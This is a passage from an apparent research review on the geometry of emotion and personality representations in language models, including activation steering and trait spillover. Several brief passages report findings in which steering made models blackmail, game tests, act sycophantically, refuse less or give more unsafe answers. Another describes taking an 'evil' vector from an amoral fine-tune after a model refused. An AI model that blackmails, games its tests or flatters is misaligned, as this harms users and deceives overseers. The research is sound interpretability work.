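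Geometry is a worse guide to combinations of traits. The same researchers mixed Big Five directions in ten ways and predicted each mixture's effect by adding up the effects of its parts. The median error was 53% of the predicted effect, about 2.5 times what noise in the scoring would produce. Some of this error may occur because scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise. *Persona cartography charting language model personality* reports that Big Five adapters from an earlier project could be combined by simple arithmetic on the weights, so the problem may depend on the model or the traits.

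The framework-design study found a similar gap between geometry and behaviour. Its researchers used the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes the vectors in turn and subtracts from each one whatever part points along the earlier ones. This put all the vectors at exact right angles but hardly changed the model's behaviour. They call this surprising, though most of the vectors were already close to right angles. When two vectors have a similarity of .1, removing the overlap turns one of them by only 6 degrees, and a similarity of .3 gives a turn of only 17. The result would be stronger evidence of a gap if the traits had overlapped more.

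The geometry may also change with the character a model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits under different prompted personas and found that they differed materially, including for assertiveness, which is close to dominance. The differences were related to how the model behaved under steering. Geng and colleagues' map comes from a model playing fictional characters, so its angles may not hold for an assistant speaking as itself. A test of the interpersonal circle would need to extract vectors for all eight octants under the same persona, then repeat this with other personas.

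Most of these models are small, and researchers can study them this way because their weights are public. In the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, seven components explain 70% of the variance among traits, compared with four each in Gemma and Qwen. For roles, the same share takes 19 components in Llama, eight in Qwen and four in Gemma. Three models from different families can't establish a trend, but larger models' traits may well vary along more dimensions than these maps suggest.

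## Evidence from emotion, the closest tested case of a circle in models

Psychologists have long arranged emotions in a circle, and several research groups have looked for that circle in language models' activations. These studies are the closest thing to a direct test of a psychological circle in models, but they cover emotions rather than character traits.

James Russell proposed in 1980 that emotions are arranged in a circle. Its horizontal axis is valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and its vertical axis is arousal, from calm to excited. Excitement is at the upper right, anger at the upper left, sadness at the lower left and serenity at the lower right. As in the interpersonal circle, the angle between two emotions should predict how strongly they correlate.

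Psychologists have mainly disagreed about where to put the axes and whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings are opposites. David Watson and Auke Tellegen argued in 1985 for turning the axes 45 degrees. One of their axes runs from sluggish to enthusiastic and the other from relaxed to distressed, so a person can feel both very enthusiastic and very distressed. Lisa Feldman Barrett and Russell argued in 1998 that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are opposites. On their account, enthusiasm and distress seem independent because both involve high arousal, which puts them only 90 degrees apart.

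A circle of emotions in a model would show that a model can learn this kind of arrangement from text, but it would not settle how the model's character traits are arranged. Emotion researchers usually treat dominance as a third dimension, separate from valence and arousal, so the emotion circle and the trait circle lie in different planes.

### Looking for the circle

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for Russell's circle in three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They worked in five steps:

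1. They took Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and recorded the model's activations at the last token of each comment.
2. For each emotion, they subtracted the average for neutral comments from the average for that emotion. This gave 27 emotion vectors.
3. They asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1, and averaged its answers over three wordings of the question.
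4. They found the principal components of the vectors and used regression to find the combination of components that best predicted the valence ratings, then did the same for arousal. They made the two resulting directions exactly perpendicular.
5. They projected the emotion vectors onto the plane of these two directions and fitted a circle to the 27 points.

Positions in the plane correlated with the ratings at .96 to .97 for valence and .79 to .87 for arousal. These correlations are inflated because the regression was fitted to the same ratings it predicted. With 27 emotions, an ordinary regression on ten random numbers per emotion would reach a correlation of about .6.

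A harder test used human ratings of 44,728 English words. Sun and colleagues projected the model's activations for each word onto the two axes, and the results correlated with the human ratings at .71 for valence and .23 for arousal. The valence axis accounts for about half of the variance in how pleasant people rated the words, but the arousal axis accounts for only about 5% of the variance in how exciting they rated them. The researchers point out that arousal depends on context, which single words lack.

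The arousal axis is also less well defined than the valence axis. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first principal component correlated with valence at .89, while no single component correlated with arousal above .54. When the researchers replaced the model's own ratings with human ones, the valence axis hardly changed, but the cosine similarity between the model-based and human-based arousal axes could be as low as about .65. This corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, more than the 45 degrees between neighbouring octants.

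### How round is it?

Sun and colleagues measure how round the arrangement is by its circularity, the mean distance of the emotions from the fitted centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring has infinite circularity because all the distances are equal. To interpret their values, we need to know the circularity of an arrangement without a ring.

Suppose the emotions fill a disc of radius R evenly, including the middle. The share of points at distance r from the centre is then proportional to r, which gives

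mean distance = 2R/3

variance = R²/2 − (2R/3)² = R²/18

circularity = (2R/3) / (R/√18) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

For a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which is densest in the middle, the same calculation gives √(π/(4 − π)), or about 1.91.

| Arrangement | Circularity |
|---|---|
| Perfect ring | infinite |
| Llama 3.1-8B, layer 5 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 3.13 |
| Evenly filled disc | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, layer 24 | 2.76 |
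| Gaussian cloud | 1.91 |

Two of the three models are therefore close to a filled disc, which has no ring. The values for the disc and the cloud assume many points and a known centre. With 27 points, the circularity of a filled disc would typically vary by about .45 from one sample to the next. Fitting the centre to the points also tends to raise circularity, because the fitted centre is the place from which the distances are most equal. Llama's 4.08 is higher than a disc would usually produce, but it is weaker evidence of a ring if layer 5 was the roundest of the model's 32 layers.

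Circularity is the inverse of the Fisher test described earlier. The three models' circularity values correspond to Fisher values of .25, .32 and .36. These are all well above the .10 cut-off for equal axes, though that cut-off came from simulations with more items.

Like the Fisher test, circularity can't detect gaps, so it may make Llama's ratings look more like a circle than they are. None of the 27 words has a valence rating between −.30 and .50, so the ratings form two columns, one pleasant and one unpleasant. Only two words, "disappointment" and "sadness", have arousal ratings below zero. Measured from the average rating, an arc of about 110 degrees at the top and another of nearly 90 degrees at the bottom contain no words.

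Even so, the circularity of these ratings, measured from their average, is about 3.8. The valence axis reproduces the ratings almost perfectly, so the emotion vectors probably have similar gaps. Much of Llama's high circularity could therefore come from the two columns. A better test would include emotions such as boredom, sleepiness and calm, which belong near the bottom of Russell's circle.

### Steering in twelve directions

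Sun and colleagues also steered Llama in 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, as it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. Separate programs scored the valence and arousal of the text on scales from 1 to 5. At full strength, the changes along the two axes were:

| Direction | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (pleasant) | +.75 | +.49 |
| 90° (aroused) | negligible | +.50 |
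| 180° (unpleasant) | −.73 | +.22 |
| 270° (calm) | negligible | −.16 |

Valence changes as the circle predicts, by equal and opposite amounts at 0 and 180 degrees and hardly at all in between. Arousal does not, because steering towards pleasantness raised it as much as steering towards arousal did, and steering towards calm had little effect. If we fit a constant and a cosine wave to the four arousal changes, the constant is .26 and the wave peaks at about 68 degrees instead of 90. The researchers' explanation for the extra arousal is that strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language both tend to sound excited.

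A developer could therefore use the two axes to make this model more excited without changing how pleasant it sounds, but making it sound more pleasant would also make it more excited. This effect can't be detected from the angle between the axes, because Sun and colleagues had made them exactly perpendicular.

Steering along the arousal axis also affects sycophancy. The researchers used multiple-choice questions in which the user states an opinion, and counted how often the model's answer matched it. On political questions, the rate was 78% without steering, 84% with more arousal and 61% with less. On a survey about language technology, less arousal reduced the rate from 97% to 84%. On philosophical questions, the rate stayed between 65% and 71%. Steering along the valence axis had less consistent effects.

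More arousal also made the model refuse fewer requests. Sun and colleagues suggest that both effects work through individual words, because words that signal compliance, such as "yes", lie further towards the pleasant and aroused side of the plane than words that signal refusal. Their evidence comes mainly from refusals, so this explanation is less certain for sycophancy.

If the result carries over to praise for business plans, a calm, warm assistant might flatter less than an enthusiastic one. This would be useful to the developer, because arousal is distinct from both warmth and dominance. But the effect is modest at steering strengths that keep the text coherent. At a strength of .20, which broke less than 2% of the text in the refusal tests, reducing arousal lowered agreement on the political questions only from 78% to 74%.

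### Larger sets of emotions

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied 171 emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and the researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories to get a vector for that emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions from each vector and removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral dialogues. Steering with the resulting vectors changed Claude's behaviour, and some made it more likely to blackmail or to game its tests.

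Sun and colleagues used ratings to find the axes. The Anthropic researchers instead took the two largest principal components and then compared them with human ratings of 45 of the emotions. The first component explained about 27% of the variance and correlated with valence at .81. The second explained about 14% and correlated with arousal at .66.

These figures come from a replication, Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, which applied the same procedure to Gemma 2 27B before any assistant training. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, then extended it to six versions of Gemma 2. Two smaller models were the subject of another replication by van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, who had each model process stories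 written by both. The table shows how strongly the first component correlates with valence and the second with arousal:

| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | .81 | .66 | Sofroniew and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude | .72 | .67 | Hollowell |
| Gemma 2, six versions | Claude | .71 to .78 | .36 to .67 | Hollowell |
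| Apertus-8B | Apertus | .72 | .17 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | .76 | .45 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | .79 | .21 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | .83 | .41 | van der Ben and colleagues |

The last four rows give the best value from any layer, which favours them slightly. Even so, every model has a strong valence axis, while the arousal axis depends on the model and the stories. In both of the smaller models, changing the author of the stories at least roughly doubled the correlation with arousal.

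The arousal axis also depends on the number of emotions analyzed. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, as many as Sun and colleagues used, the median correlation between the second component and arousal fell from .67 to .43. In Gemma 2 27B, the axis was stable only from layer 27 of 46 onwards, and its direction sometimes reversed in earlier layers. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated, though its correlation in Gemma almost exactly matches the one in Claude.

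Valence partly reflects vocabulary. Hollowell averaged the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, which ignores word order and context. The first component of these averages correlated with valence at .48, but the second correlated with arousal at only .18. A search for warmth and dominance could find the same imbalance if warm replies use more distinctive words than dominant ones. Running this check on the trait vectors too would help show how much of their geometry reflects word choice alone.

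These studies show that valence and arousal are two important axes, but not that the emotions form a ring. In Gemma 2 27B, the first three components explain 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The first two would be equal in a circle, but here the first is twice as large as the second. The second is barely larger than the third, so there is no clear reason to stop at two. The largest component lines up with valence, which slightly favours Russell's axes in the dispute over how to rotate the axes of human emotion. But the size of that component also depends on which emotion words are included.

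The dispute over opposites remains open for models because principal component analysis, which always subtracts the average vector first, can make unrelated emotions look like opposites. Suppose all pleasant emotions share one vector p and all unpleasant ones share another vector q, at right angles to p and equally long. With equal numbers of each, the average is (p + q)/2. Subtracting it leaves (p − q)/2 for the pleasant emotions and (q − p)/2 for the unpleasant ones. These are exact opposites, so the analysis finds a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant. To find out whether cold is the opposite of warm in a model, a researcher has to compare the two vectors before subtracting the average.

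### A V instead of a ring

Some human data on emotions look more like a V than a circle. Neutral feelings are at the point of the V, and arousal rises as feelings become more pleasant or more unpleasant. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) report the same shape in two models, and then in a third with 70 billion parameters.

Researchers trained a classifier for each pair of emotions to tell the two apart using the model's activations, instead of comparing vectors. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart they placed the two emotions on a map. In Gemma-2-9B, the map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of 42 layers.

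A V could be a single row of emotions, from bad through neutral to good, that the mapping method has bent, as it bent the row of legislators in the House of Representatives. Choi and Weber have some evidence for this. A method that straightens the curve preserved which emotions were near each other better than an ordinary map when both had one dimension, but made almost no difference with two. So one curved line can describe much of the V without a separate arousal axis.

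However, the full arrangement is far from one-dimensional. The effective rank was about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B and 9 to 14 for 16 emotions in Mistral-7B. The method probably inflates these numbers, because it bases distance on classifier accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. In Gemma the classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy, so most pairs of emotions were almost equally far apart, and points that are all equally far apart need nearly as many dimensions as there are points.

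### Training a circle into a model

If models don't form a clean ring by themselves, a developer could train them to. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, did this with 12 emotions spaced 30 degrees apart. They added a trainable layer to several models and compared training goals. One goal pushed every emotion away from all the others. Another pushed the cosine similarity between two texts toward the cosine of the angle between their emotions on the circle, as in a perfect circumplex.

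They scored the results in two ways. Clustering quality, from 0 to 1, measures how well the texts for each emotion form a group of their own. Alignment is the correlation between distances in the model and distances on the psychologists' circle. The table shows the averages for the version with a standard added layer:

| Model | Clustering: separate emotions | Clustering: circle | Alignment: separate emotions | Alignment: circle |
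|---|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | .76 | .72 | .32 | .76 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | .76 | .64 | .31 | .75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .73 | .58 | .36 | .73 |

Training the models to arrange emotions in a circle more than doubled the alignment in all three models but made the emotions harder to tell apart, because neighbours are only 30 degrees apart when 12 emotions sit on a circle. In a space with many dimensions, all 12 can be at right angles to one another. With only a few emotions, or in a space compressed to a few dimensions, the circle did about as well as the alternatives.

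A high alignment score doesn't by itself show that a model arranges emotions in a circle, because Yamauchi and Aizawa add four steps to the distance between two emotions whenever one is positive and the other negative. If six neighbouring emotions were positive and the other six negative, a perfect circle would score .84, but a model that only distinguished positive from negative emotions would score .90. The untrained mE5 model's score of .57 could therefore reflect valence alone. Plots of the trained models do show a ring, so this problem doesn't affect the main result.

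An interpersonal circle would give developers a simple description of a model's traits, but less precise control over them. Neighbouring octants would overlap, so detecting or steering one trait would always involve the traits beside it. More than two dimensions would help a model distinguish an unassuming reply from a submissive one. However, the experiment tested only how well models classify text, not whether training a circle into them makes their own replies easier to control.

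### Circles that models compute with

Language models do contain clear circles for some concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. They found that the activations for the seven days lay in order around a circle, as did those for the 12 months, and they found evidence that some models use these circles to solve the problems. GPT-2 also had the circles but could not solve the problems, so a circle in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it.

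A circle of days represents a single quantity that repeats, since each date falls on exactly one day and adding seven days leads back to the same day. A circle of emotions or traits is a set of separate vectors, and no single quantity cycles through them. The middle of this circle also has a meaning, because a reply can be warm to any degree, including not at all, while no day corresponds to the middle of the week's circle.

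This difference matters for steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of changing a model's answer from one day of the week to another. They averaged Llama 3.1-8B's activations for each answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they replaced the model's activations with points along either the curve or the straight line between the two days' averages, and recorded the model's answers.

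Following the curve from Monday to Thursday made the answer pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, the answer skipped the days in between. Monday and Thursday would be about 154 degrees apart on a perfect circle, so the midpoint of the straight line between them would be only about a fifth of the radius from the centre, far from any day. Across days, months, letters and ages, the straight line took the model's answers about 2.8 times as far from its normal range as the curve did.

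Wurgaft and colleagues call this manifold steering, where a manifold is a curve or surface on which the activations normally lie. They argue that developers should look for the right geometry instead of the right direction. None of their tasks involves emotion or character, though, and for traits on a flat circle, following the curve adds little. Moving from warm to dominant still means adding a blend of the same two vectors. The midpoint of the straight line between them already points to 45 degrees, and its length is .71 times the circle's radius, which a higher steering strength corrects.

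Curved paths would matter more if traits, like days, were separate states with nothing between them. Even the days may not form a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama's activations around the weekday circle at an early layer and found that the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between. The output changed more smoothly when they steered at a late layer, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done.

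Gupta and colleagues also looked for text that would produce activations between two days, such as a mention of late evening on Monday. Changing the time of day moved the activations by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Steering along the circle hardly changed the model's predicted time for an event. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters, with nothing between them. The circle represents the order of the days, but the points between the days don't seem to represent anything.

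The interpersonal circle is a stronger claim because it implies that a trait at 22.5 degrees is a real blend of warm and gregarious. A developer could test this by steering the model in small steps from one octant to the next and checking whether its replies change gradually or in jumps. Finding eight vectors in the right order would not test it.

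## Evidence from steering and combining personality traits

Similar directions inside a model only suggest that two traits will change together. Researchers can test this directly by steering one trait and scoring the others. Changes in the other traits are called spillover, and a circular arrangement would produce a different pattern of spillover than independent axes would.

### What each structure predicts

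Suppose that a model's score on trait b depends on how far its activations lie along that trait's direction. Adding the vector for trait a at strength α then changes the score by

Δ(a, b) = α × (cosine similarity of a and b)

If traits are arranged in a circle, steering trait a with strength α should change trait b by α cos(a − b), where a and b are the traits' angles on the circle. Steering warmth should then raise gregariousness by 71% as much as warmth itself, leave dominance unchanged, and lower coldness by as much as warmth rises. If traits lie on independent axes, steering one should not change the others. If there is a general evaluative factor, each trait has a desirability score q and the change is α · q(a) · q(b), so steering one desirable trait should raise all the others.

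Dominance separates these predictions better than warmth does. The table shows what should happen to each octant when a researcher steers towards dominance, assuming that dominance counts as good:

| Octant scored | Circle | Independent axes | Good-to-bad dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0 | 0 | rises |
| gregarious | +.71 | 0 | rises |
| dominant | +1 | +1 | rises |
| vindictive | +.71 | 0 | falls |
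| cold | 0 | 0 | falls |
| avoidant | −.71 | 0 | falls |
| unassertive | −1 | −1 if it shares dominance's axis | falls |
| exploitable | −.71 | 0 | falls |

The vindictive row is the most useful for telling a circle from a good-to-bad dimension. If the traits form a circle, making a model more dominant also makes it more arrogant, but if they lie along a good-to-bad dimension, it makes the model less arrogant. Correlated axes are compatible with any values in this table.

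### Interference between the Big Five

The most complete measurements of spillover cover the Big Five. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), Bhandari and colleagues extracted a vector for each factor from texts labelled high or low on it, using one Llama and one Mistral model, each with 8 billion parameters. They steered each trait up and down by the same amount and asked the model interview-style questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. A vector's effect on a trait is that trait's score after steering up minus its score after steering down, so it can't exceed 4.

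They repeated this with the original set of vectors and five altered sets whose vectors overlapped less. For two of the altered sets, they removed or weakened only the larger overlaps. For the third, they used the same Gram–Schmidt procedure as the framework-design study. For the last two, they adjusted all five vectors at once. One of these last two methods was meant to be gentler, but in Llama both made the vectors exactly perpendicular and gave nearly the same results.

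With the original vectors, steering openness in Llama raised openness by 3.1 and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. Mistral's neuroticism vector barely worked. For the other nine vectors, the largest spillover averaged 102% of the intended effect. Putting the vectors at right angles only reduced this to 89%. The full results for the right-angle vectors are below, with Llama first and Mistral second:

| Trait steered | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
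|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.9 / 3.1 | 1.9 / 2.3 | 3.0 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 2.8 | −3.0 / −2.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 / 1.1 | 2.9 / 2.4 | −1.1 / 0.7 | 2.6 / 2.0 | −2.0 / −1.6 |
| Extraversion | 1.9 / 2.4 | −0.4 / 2.1 | 3.0 / 3.3 | 1.3 / 3.0 | −2.5 / −1.6 |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 / 2.0 | 2.8 / 0.6 | 2.4 / 2.2 | 3.7 / 2.8 | −3.1 / −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 / −0.5 | −2.5 / −0.9 | −1.6 / −1.1 | −3.1 / −0.5 | 3.3 / −0.1 |

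Most of the changes in the table seem to follow a single dimension from good to bad. For example, steering openness raises the other three desirable traits and lowers neuroticism in both models. If we reverse neuroticism so that high scores are good on every trait, a single dimension accounts for 88% of the squared changes in Llama and 94% in Mistral, compared with 20% for five independent traits of equal strength.

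The exception is that steering conscientiousness in Llama lowers extraversion. A second dimension accounts for another 10% of Llama's squared changes, with conscientiousness and agreeableness at one end and extraversion and openness at the other. The "self-restraint" axis in the circle of metatraits that Strus and colleagues tested has the same four traits with the same signs. But on a circle the two dimensions would be equal in size, and Llama's first is more than eight times as large as its second. In Mistral, steering conscientiousness slightly raises extraversion, so the exception may be particular to Llama.

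Only extraversion and agreeableness belong to the interpersonal plane. In human ratings they are 86 degrees apart, so a circle predicts that steering one will change the other by about 7% of the intended effect. The actual change was 42% to 92%. A circle alone can't explain this, but a circle combined with a good-to-bad dimension could.

### Why right angles did not stop the spillover

The framework-design study also found that putting vectors at right angles hardly changed behaviour, but most of its vectors overlapped little to begin with. Bhandari and colleagues' vectors overlapped much more, with at least one pair above .5, so their study is the stronger test.

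Even so, we should not expect their method to remove all the spillover. Suppose the vectors for two traits are 60 degrees apart, with a similarity of .5. Spreading them evenly to 90 degrees turns each one outwards by 15 degrees, so the new vector for the first trait is 75 degrees from the *original* vector for the second, with a similarity of .26. The judge's definition of the second trait has not changed, so steering the first should still shift the second, by about half as much as before. To remove the spillover, the developer would have to put the new vector for the first trait at right angles to the original vector for the second.

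The same reasoning applies to all five traits. Bhandari and colleagues report that Llama's right-angle vectors retained .83 to .94 of the original signal. If this is the cosine similarity between the new and old vectors, overlap between the vectors should typically produce spillover of 18% to 34% of the intended effect. The spillover was 57% to 93%, so overlap explains only part of it.

The rest could come from the model or from how the researchers measured it. The steering may have been too strong, since many of the effects are near 3 on a scale that allows at most 4. If several traits are close to their limits, their changes will look similar even if one responded much more strongly than the others. Weaker steering might show the differences between them more clearly.

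The judge may also have rated good answers favorably on every trait. Steering a trait down often made the text less fluent, and the judge could have rated clumsy writing as careless and unimaginative. Differences in fluency can't fully explain the results, though, because in one of the right-angle sets, Llama's fluency differed by only 0.2 points between high and low extraversion, while openness changed by 2.0 and neuroticism by −2.8.

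The samples also seem small. The published averages are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, which suggests that each one comes from only eight to ten questions.

The Gram–Schmidt vectors look more promising once a probable sign error is corrected. In Llama, steering "up" on conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0, and the researchers concluded that the procedure had destroyed the vectors' meaning. But Gram–Schmidt can't reverse a vector, because what remains after the subtraction still points partly in the original direction. The more likely cause is the software for this calculation, which often flips signs. With the sign restored, the vector raises conscientiousness by 3.0, lowers extraversion by 2.3 and changes the other three traits by no more than about 0.2. The procedure worked less well in Mistral, where agreeableness rose as much as conscientiousness.

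### Studies that report separate controls

Other researchers report that they can control personality traits separately. In the best known of these results, *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted a vector for each end of every Big Five trait, such as outgoing and solitary. On a benchmark of situational questions, steering Llama-3-8B with these vectors scored 9.60 out of 10, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning. The score adds up how strongly the model shows each of two opposite traits when steered towards it. It does not include any other traits, so a vector could get full marks while changing the whole personality.

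Some of the vectors that Feng and colleagues describe as approximately orthogonal overlap a great deal. The vectors for calm and dependable have a cosine similarity of .75 (an angle of 41 degrees), and those for outgoing and careless have a similarity of .64.

They did measure spillover for a few selected traits in Qwen2.5-7B. They varied the strength of the compassionate vector while holding the outgoing vector constant. Each unit of steering raised agreeableness by about 5.3 points out of 100 and extraversion by 0.6, or 11% as much. This is far less spillover than Bhandari and colleagues found for the same two factors. However, both scores were already high, at 85 for extraversion and 91 for agreeableness, so neither had much room to rise. This pair of traits is also a poor test of whether traits form a circle or independent axes, because both structures predict almost no spillover between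 them.

They also tried nervous and careless, which have a similarity of .60. Strong steering towards nervousness raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. The simple geometric prediction is 60%, which is too high here, whereas the geometric prediction was too low for Bhandari and colleagues' data.

The two studies used different models, vectors and judges, so it is hard to know which to believe. Feng and colleagues have better evidence that their judge is accurate, since its scores correlated at .91 on average with those of three human experts. Bhandari and colleagues scored every trait, so they were less likely to miss spillover.

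Some side effects of steering may not appear in personality scores. When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen towards inventiveness, it gave unsafe responses to 29.8% of harmful prompts, up from 25.3%. Steering it towards nervousness lowered the share to 21.1%. If traits lay along a single good-to-bad dimension, inventiveness should have lowered the share and nervousness should have raised it.

### Steering several traits at once

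A vector extracted from an unmodified model may work less well once another vector has shifted the activations. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, address this by training the vectors in sequence, a method they call sequential adaptive steering. They train each new vector on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts, so it has to work in both conditions.

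They aimed for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness in Llama-3-8B. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how surprising the text is to a language model, and a large increase usually means that the text is breaking down:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
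| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

This is evidence against a single good-to-bad dimension, on which extraversion would have fallen as neuroticism rose. It is compatible with a circle, where high extraversion and low agreeableness combine to give dominance. Using the human angles for these two factors, the changes in the table point to about 110 degrees, which is dominant and slightly cold. But Hoppe and colleagues give numbers only for the three traits they targeted, and show the other two, openness and conscientiousness, only in a plot. The model also had to respond to each questionnaire statement in fewer than 15 words.

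*Persona Cartography* (2026) changes the model's weights instead. The researchers trained adapters to amplify or suppress each of the Big Five traits in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Increasing an adapter's strength mostly moved its trait steadily, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up.

This project did score all five traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, each adapter changed its own trait the most but also changed others. The training instructions were to keep the other four traits constant, so the results show that a developer can train traits to be fairly separate, not that they were already separate. The training itself also had side effects. A control adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged affected how often the model wrongly apologised almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did.

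*Personality in weight space*, a study of 134 adapters, suggests that some traits can be changed more independently than others. It reports that its warmth direction moved agreeableness ten times as much as it moved the other four scales on average, while its fearful-withdrawal direction moved all five about equally.

### A larger model and longer answers

Most of these models are small, but Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted each trait. The five directions were nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence of independence, because each regression fitted thousands of weights, one for each activation value, to at most 41 different trait scores.

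To test steering, researchers gave the model ten statements, half extraverted and half introverted, and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. Their most reliable vector moved its choices from introverted to extraverted in steady steps. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect. Steering also made little difference to open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer.

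Frising and Balcells suggest that the customer-service setting may override the steering, or that personality may be hard to see in such answers. For developers, this means that a vector that works on a questionnaire may do little in conversation. The researchers did not score the other four traits in the steering test, so it can't show whether steering one trait changes the others.

The studies differ so much in what they measured that their claims about independence are hard to compare:

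| Study | Traits scored when steering | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | all five | largest averaged 89% of the intended effect with right-angle vectors |
| Feng and colleagues, benchmark | target only | not measured |
| Feng and colleagues, selected traits | two or three | 11% and 18% |
| Hoppe and colleagues | three targets, with the other two in a plot | no figures |
| *Persona Cartography* | all five | smaller than the intended effect |
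| Frising and Balcells | target only | not measured |

Where researchers scored every trait, they found that changing one trait also shifted others, so the traits are unlikely to be strictly independent. The size of this spillover varies too much for a developer to assume a typical value.

### Traits that models already have, or resist

A circle also requires opposite traits to respond by equal amounts. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that models differ greatly in how far they will move on different traits. They tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, scoring each from 0 to 100, and sorted them into three groups:

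- Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it.
- Steerable traits started below 70 and gained at least 10 points.
- Intractable traits started below 70 and gained less, or the model would not produce the examples needed to extract a vector.

In Qwen, 24 traits were natural, 28 steerable and one intractable. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models, as were patience and gentleness. The traits that responded most to steering were mostly exaggerated or undesirable, such as hyperbole and impoliteness.

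A model trained as an assistant starts near one side of the interpersonal circle. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.8 for compassion before any steering, and strong steering raised this only to 97.1. Steering at the same strength raised self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8, although it raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2. Steering toward either end of a trait can therefore have little effect, either because the model already shows that end strongly or because it resists the change.

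The scale's limits can distort a circle even if one exists. Suppose that a model scores 91 out of 100 for warmth, and that steering would change the score by up to 40 points if the scale had no limit. Steering towards 0, 45 or 315 degrees can add only 9 points, while steering towards 180 degrees can subtract all 40. If we fit a constant and a cosine to the eight results, the height of the wave comes out at 25 points instead of 40. Because the scale stops at 100, the constant comes out at −9, which makes it look as if steering in any direction makes the model colder.

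Zeng and colleagues did not steer traits in reverse, so their results don't show whether opposite traits mirror each other. When the original gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples of evil behaviour, they extracted the evil vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding this vector to the original model raised its score for evil to as much as 61.6. Researchers could use the same method for the vindictive octant if a model refused to play a vindictive character.

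### What happens when two traits are combined

A circle also predicts which traits can be combined. If a researcher steers towards two traits with equal strength, each one changes by its usual amount multiplied by 1 + cos(angle between them):

| Angle between the traits | Effect on each trait, compared with steering it alone |
|---|---|
| 45° | 1.71 times |
| 90° | the same |
| 135° | .29 times |
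| 180° | none |

If the traits are arranged in a circle, the two traits in a pair should strengthen each other in eight of the 28 pairs of octants, weaken each other in 12 and not interact in the other eight. If the traits lie along independent axes, combining two of them should never weaken either one.

Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs. In 67 pairs, one remained strong while the other lost more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. In the other 40, both traits lost more than 20 points. If the traits lay along independent axes, we would expect less interference.

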